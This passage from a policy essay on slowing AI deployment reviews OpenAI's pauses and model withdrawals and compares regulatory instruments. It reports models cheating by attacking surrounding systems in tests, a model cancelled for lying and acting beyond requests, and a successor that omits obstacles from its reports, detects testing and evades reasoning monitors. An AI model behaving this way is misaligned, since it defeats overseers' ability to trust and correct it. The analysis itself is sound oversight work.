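After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training computers, monitor agents more closely and raise its standards for their behaviour. One large training run stayed paused until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other jobs waited until staff could move them to more secure systems, and that safety research went first.

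OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model for further testing because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported on 7 August. By September, OpenAI had reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the July incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

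A score of zero does not rule out cheating. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, a model that cheats 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero. Among 1,200 agents, a 3% rate would mean 36 attackers. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Still, of the five cases, this one has the clearest record of what a developer did with extra time, though the record covers only about a month.

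OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled that launch on 28 September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the new model was supposed to be better at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. The public lost little, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale.

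Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of the alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI added protections before releasing it.

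OpenAI withheld a model that failed its standards and soon had one that passed, which is how a safety check should work. But on these results, the new model was not clearly better than the one OpenAI had been selling since September, and in some respects it was harder to supervise. OpenAI had kept a worse model from the public without solving the underlying problem.

### Which harms each instrument can reach

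The five cases mostly involve voluntary restraint and temporary bans. The table adds three other ways of slowing deployment.

| Instrument | Example | Harms it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restraint | GPT-6.1 Astra | Dangers the developer notices, including those of internal use | Competitors carry on, and the developer may profit from the harm |
| Temporary ban | ChatGPT in Italy | Harms already visible in a product | VPNs, substitutes and downloaded models |
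| Approval before release | Permits for driverless cars | Faults that tests can reveal in advance | Harms nobody tests for, and internal use |
| Limits by use or age group | Mythos 5 for trusted partners | Harms concentrated in one use or group | Errors in checking who the user is |
| Staged expansion tied to evidence | Waymo's growth city by city | Harms that appear early and grow with use | Very rare or slow harms, and a single disaster |

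Voluntary restraint is the quickest way to slow deployment, because the developer sees the problem first and needs nobody's permission to act, but it is also the least dependable. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic was insisting that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Restraint also has internal drawbacks. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's remark that an earlier pause took away "a well loved system" and set back the company's own progress.

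A ban can force an unwilling company to act, as Italy's did. It works best on products that a regulator can see and that have few substitutes. It would do little about apps that make fake nude pictures with a downloaded model, though it could still stop app stores from selling those apps.

Requiring approval before release can prevent harm, but only if the approver knows what to look for. California suspended Cruise less than eleven weeks after allowing it to run a paid, round-the-clock service in San Francisco. The permit did not prevent the accident, but it let the state respond quickly, because withdrawing a permit is easier than proving in court that a company broke the law. For internal use, the equivalent would be a check before training continues or staff get access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier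 training run of this kind continues. At present, the company would be assessing its own safety unless outsiders reviewed the documents.

Limits by use or age are better suited to harms such as those alleged in the suicide lawsuits, because they don't affect most users. Their weakness is that the checks used to enforce them make mistakes. OpenAI shelved an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in March 2026 partly because its age checks made too many errors, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Suppose a service has 45 million adult users and 5 million under 18. A check that mistakes 10% of the minors for adults and wrongly turns away 3% of the adults would let in 500,000 minors and shut out 1.35 million adults. A stricter check might let in only 100,000 minors, but if it wrongly turned away 15% of the adults, it would shut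 out 6.75 million.

Staged expansion comes closest to the adaptive speed limits that economists recommend, if each stage lasts long enough to produce evidence. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went to selected organisations first and would reach ordinary subscribers "in the coming days". A few days may be long enough to detect a crude attack, but not a habit that takes months to harm someone. None of the five delays followed a published schedule stating in advance what evidence would allow the next stage.

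### Did anyone use the time?

People did useful work during each of the five delays. That supports part of premise 4, which holds that slower deployment would give institutions time and that they would use it. But most of the work was engineering by the developers and their partners, who studied GPT-2, repaired software flaws and retrained models. The two regulators involved, in Italy and California, relied on powers they already had.

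The closest thing to a new rule of responsibility is a California law, passed in September 2024, that lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers had no driver to ticket. The law took effect in July 2026, more than two and a half years after the state suspended Cruise. Waymo was driving in San Francisco the whole time, so it is hard to attribute the law to the suspension. A delay of four weeks or even nine months is also too short to pass most legislation, and when the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, deployment continued.

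Delays seem to have been more productive when someone had specified what would end them. Italy gave OpenAI a list of conditions, and OpenAI met many of them in about two weeks. In August the company set security requirements for its own training and restarted the large run after putting them in place. California gave Cruise no date, and regaining the state's trust was a much vaguer task than changing the software. A critic who wants deployment to wait for institutions could follow Italy's example by naming the missing rule, the body that should write it and the date by which that body must report.

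Five cases can't establish how often slowing deployment works. Even if they were a random sample and all five had gone well, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, since at that rate five successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. They aren't a random sample, because companies publicise their restraint, especially when it makes a model sound powerful, and a delay in which nobody did anything useful is unlikely to become well known.

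Italy's month without ChatGPT comes closest to an experiment, because neighbouring countries kept access. Economists used the comparison to measure programmers' output, but not whether anyone's privacy improved. OpenAI offered its new objection form to users across Europe, so Italy's neighbours got much of the benefit without losing ChatGPT.
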